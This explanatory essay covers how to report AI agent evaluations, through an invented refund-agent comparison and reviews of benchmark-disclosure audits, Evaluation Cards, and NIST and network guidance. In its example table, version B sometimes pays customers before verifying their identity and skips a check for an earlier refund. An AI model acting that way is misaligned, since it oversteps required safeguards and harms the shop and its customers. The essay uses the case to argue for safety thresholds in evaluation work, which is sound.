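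Each figure should link to the records behind it, because even a precise score can be hard to trace. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects published results in a common format. One of its examples is the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks, but the number is GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced problems in one of those benchmarks, MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis.

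### The report on version B

In the invented example, the top layer looks like this:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the 100 tasks | 1 | 5 |
| Tasks with a payment before the identity check | Not yet counted | 4 in the first run, 11 over five runs |
| Passes that skipped the check for an earlier refund, first run | Not yet counted | 10 |
| Tasks passed, first run | 80 | 84 |
| Gain over A | – | 4 points (95% interval −5 to +13) |
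| Changes from A, first run | – | 12 tasks fixed, 8 broken |
| Average pass rate | Unknown | 83% (±5.6 points for tasks of this kind) |
| Tasks passed in all five runs | Unknown | 68 |
| Estimated pass rate with the real mix of requests | Unknown | 68–78% |
| Tasks passed within three minutes, first run | 78 | 75 |
| Cost per request | $0.40 | $0.90 |

Four notes go under the table:

- On the same tasks, a short script passed 52 and the shop's clerks passed 93.
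- B's 16 failures in the first run include three grader errors and two crashes. Nobody has checked A's 20 failures for either.
- The tests cover 7 of 18 combinations of behaviour and condition. In no task does a customer press the agent to skip the identity check, or the payment tool time out.
- The team has replaced the simulated customer since these runs.

The early payments are near the top because they could stop the release regardless of the other figures. A reader who reads only the first few lines will still see them.

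The full summary makes a weak case for releasing B, even though B looked better on scores alone, 84 to 80. Its lead may be due to chance, it costs more than twice as much per request, and it passes fewer tasks in the time customers will wait. It also sometimes pays people before checking who they are, which is reason enough to hold it back.

The gaps in A's column also matter because A is already serving customers. If it also makes early payments, the shop has a more urgent problem than choosing between versions. Four more runs of A would cost $160 and probably show whether it does.

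The team also has more options than releasing B or keeping A. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that safety evaluations inform which safeguards the company releases with a model, as well as whether the model is ready. The shop could block the payment tool in both versions until the identity check succeeds, then rerun the tasks. It could also put the old model in the new scaffold, a combination that passed 85 tasks.

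The middle layer shows an engineer where to start. Here are five of its 100 rows:

| Task | Behaviour tested | A, one run | B, five runs | Verdict on B's first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Refunds the right amount | Passed | 0 of 5 | Wrong outcome |
| 37 | Verifies identity before paying | Passed | 3 of 5 | Forbidden action |
| 58 | Hands unclear cases to a person | Failed | 5 of 5 | Pass |
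| 64 | Refunds the right amount | Passed | 5 of 5 | Pass, but skipped the check for an earlier refund |
| 81 | Declines refunds after thirty days | Passed | 0 of 5 | Grader error, confirmed |

B has the same score on tasks 12 and 81, but an engineer has to fix the agent for one and the grader for the other. Task 64 has a perfect score but still needs attention. Each row links to the transcripts in the bottom layer, which also holds the provenance record for each run.

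### One score, minimum thresholds or a profile

Some lines of the summary favour B and others favour A, so a team that combines them into one weighted score can choose the winner by setting the weights after seeing the results. Suppose the shop combines the number of tasks passed with the number passed within three minutes. With equal weights, B wins by 79.5 to 79. If the three-minute figure gets two-thirds of the weight, A wins by 78.7 to 78.

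Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results on other measures can't offset safety failures. Counting only the early payments, B's safety score is 0.96. If safety were averaged equally with consistency, predictability and robustness, those payments would lower B's overall score by just 0.01, and a 0.04 rise in consistency would offset that. Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from industries where failures can kill people. In US aviation, for example, the target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, however well the rest of the flight goes.

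Minimum thresholds suit this kind of failure better. The shop could reject any version that pays before the identity check even once during testing. A short test can easily miss a rare violation, so the rule also has to specify the number of trials.

Thresholds work less well on noisy measures. A minimum pass rate of 80% would have rejected B on its second run and accepted it on the other four. Applying the threshold to an average over several runs would be better.

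A third option is to publish a profile, which lists the measures side by side and leaves the weighing to the reader. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, rate papers in five areas. They publish all five ratings next to an unweighted mean, because they didn't want to argue about which area matters most. The unweighted mean is still a choice of weights, since it treats the areas as equally important. Reuel and colleagues avoid the issue by not assigning grades, pass marks or rankings for completeness.

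A profile is a sensible choice for a public database, whose readers have many purposes. The shop has a single decision to make, and with only a profile, people could argue for whichever line suits them. It should first set thresholds for failures that no other strength can offset. Then it can rank the versions that meet those thresholds by one measure chosen in advance, and keep the profile visible so that people can question the choice.

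### What benchmark papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code, and still couldn't tell which report to cite.

They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older, static ones, along with the material published with the code. In each area, a paper could score 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed). These are the averages:

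| Area | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures by category | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its test environment by digest. AgentBench scored highest among them, at 0.70, partly because it counts failures by category, such as invalid actions and running out of turns. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20.

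One person scored each paper once, and some scores look inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both describe how the models chose tokens and how many attempts they had, and neither names the software that ran the open models. Yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for its settings and AgentBench got 1. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reported the computing used for training, but SWE-bench got 0 even though its paper also reported training time for a model.

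These problems don't explain the gap between the two groups. Without cost, the mean is still only 0.47 for the agent papers, against 0.71 for the static benchmark papers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent papers' mean is lower partly because it includes the scaffold area, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks. But the agent papers scored higher in that area than they did overall, and their mean would fall to 0.36 without it.

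The audit covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that report results on them may disclose more. A low score doesn't mean the experiment was bad. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, so they recommend that harnesses record the information automatically. They wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agent projects save a record at the end of every run.

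### The wider public record

*Evaluation Cards* covers far more material: about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found large gaps in it:

- Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the limit on output tokens from 95.6%.
- All of the combinations for agent benchmarks lacked the evaluation plan and its limits.
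- The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the system looks for, which consists of 28 fields.
- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

For the 180 pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained an average of 16.6% of them.

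Some of these gaps may come from how the data was collected. The system converts files from other harnesses and copies results from leaderboards, so a blank field can mean that the software missed something the original source disclosed. A missing temperature can also mean that the provider doesn't let users set one. The 100% figure for agent limits is especially doubtful, since benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench do publish their time limits.

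When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results (51.9%). But only 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party had a difference that large, so 51.9% shouldn't be taken as the normal rate of disagreement. The threshold also ignores chance variation, so the difference on a small benchmark could exceed it even if both organizations had used the same settings.

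### What official guidance asks for

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency. NIST released a first draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

The draft focuses on model capabilities, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. In its comment, Princeton University urges NIST to widen the scope and make reliability a separate objective. For a refund agent, that would mean deciding before the test how consistent it must be, as well as how often it must succeed.

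The text was probably still a draft in early December 2026. NIST's list of announcements at that time didn't include a final version, but it didn't include the January draft either, so the list is weak evidence.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its own guidance in July 2026. It considers averages useful for headline comparisons but insufficient by themselves, and asks evaluators to:

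- keep full logs of the model under test and of any judge
- label each run as debugging, development or a final test
- report a margin of uncertainty
- keep a record of the settings they tried and rejected
- report any remarks by the model about being tested.

The network also wants evaluators to match the statistic to the purpose, using an average for typical performance and a worst-case figure for risk. This supports giving B's early payments their own line in the summary.

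It recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results only from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustment and 20–30% for the final result. The shop has used the same 100 tasks for both. Keeping back 25 of them would have doubled the width of the error bar on the final score, so the shop would do better to write new tasks for the final test.

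The guidance leaves out two subjects that matter to the shop. The network says many of its practices apply to agents but refers readers to other sources, including Rabanser and colleagues, for the details. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help the shop weigh B's higher pass rate against its higher cost.

### The costs of a fuller report

Most of the summary takes little extra compute or labor, because the harness already has the failed assertions, token counts, times and settings. Repeated runs take more compute, and some parts of the summary take people's time.

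Five runs of B cost the shop $450, which is easy to justify for a system that handles money. Other tests cost much more. One run of GPT-6 Astra on all 77 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost about $30,600 before any discount for cached tokens, so five would cost about $153,000. Evaluators sometimes save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi consider reasonable as long as the report states which tasks were used. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, and what evaluators with little money should do first.

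Text takes little space to store. A typical trial of B contains about 76,000 tokens of new text, or roughly 300 kilobytes, so all 500 trials would fit in about 150 megabytes. Screenshots and environment images take up far more space.

Privacy is a greater concern because the real conversations that the shop sampled to find gaps in its tests, unlike the simulated ones, contain personal details. The report can give the number of conversations of each type without quoting them. The shop can also limit access to the originals and delete them after a fixed period.

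Publishing transcripts can spoil a test because they contain the tasks and often the answers, which later models may learn in training or find online. The network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. NIST has launched a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warns against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

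Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) argues that keeping methods, code and data private makes an evaluation harder for others to examine or build on. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by auditing the benchmark's public tasks, which outsiders could not have done with hidden ones.

One compromise is to publish the summary, a few retired tasks and their transcripts, and let an independent evaluator see the rest. Anthropic has adopted a similar arrangement for its safety work. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The public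 still has to trust the evaluator, so it matters that the evaluator holds no shares in the company.

Many readers will ignore most of a long report. The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions, because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details. *Evaluation Cards* therefore displays the same records in a research view, which lists each missing setting, and a summary view, which uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

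The people interviewed generally liked the system, and one said it saved a great deal of time. That doesn't show they would make different or better decisions with it, and Reuel and colleagues still plan to test it systematically with users. A company could run its own simple experiment with pairs of old versions whose later performance it already knows. Half of its managers would see only the two pass rates for each pair, and the other half the one-screen summaries. The company could then compare how often each group chose the version that turned out better for customers.
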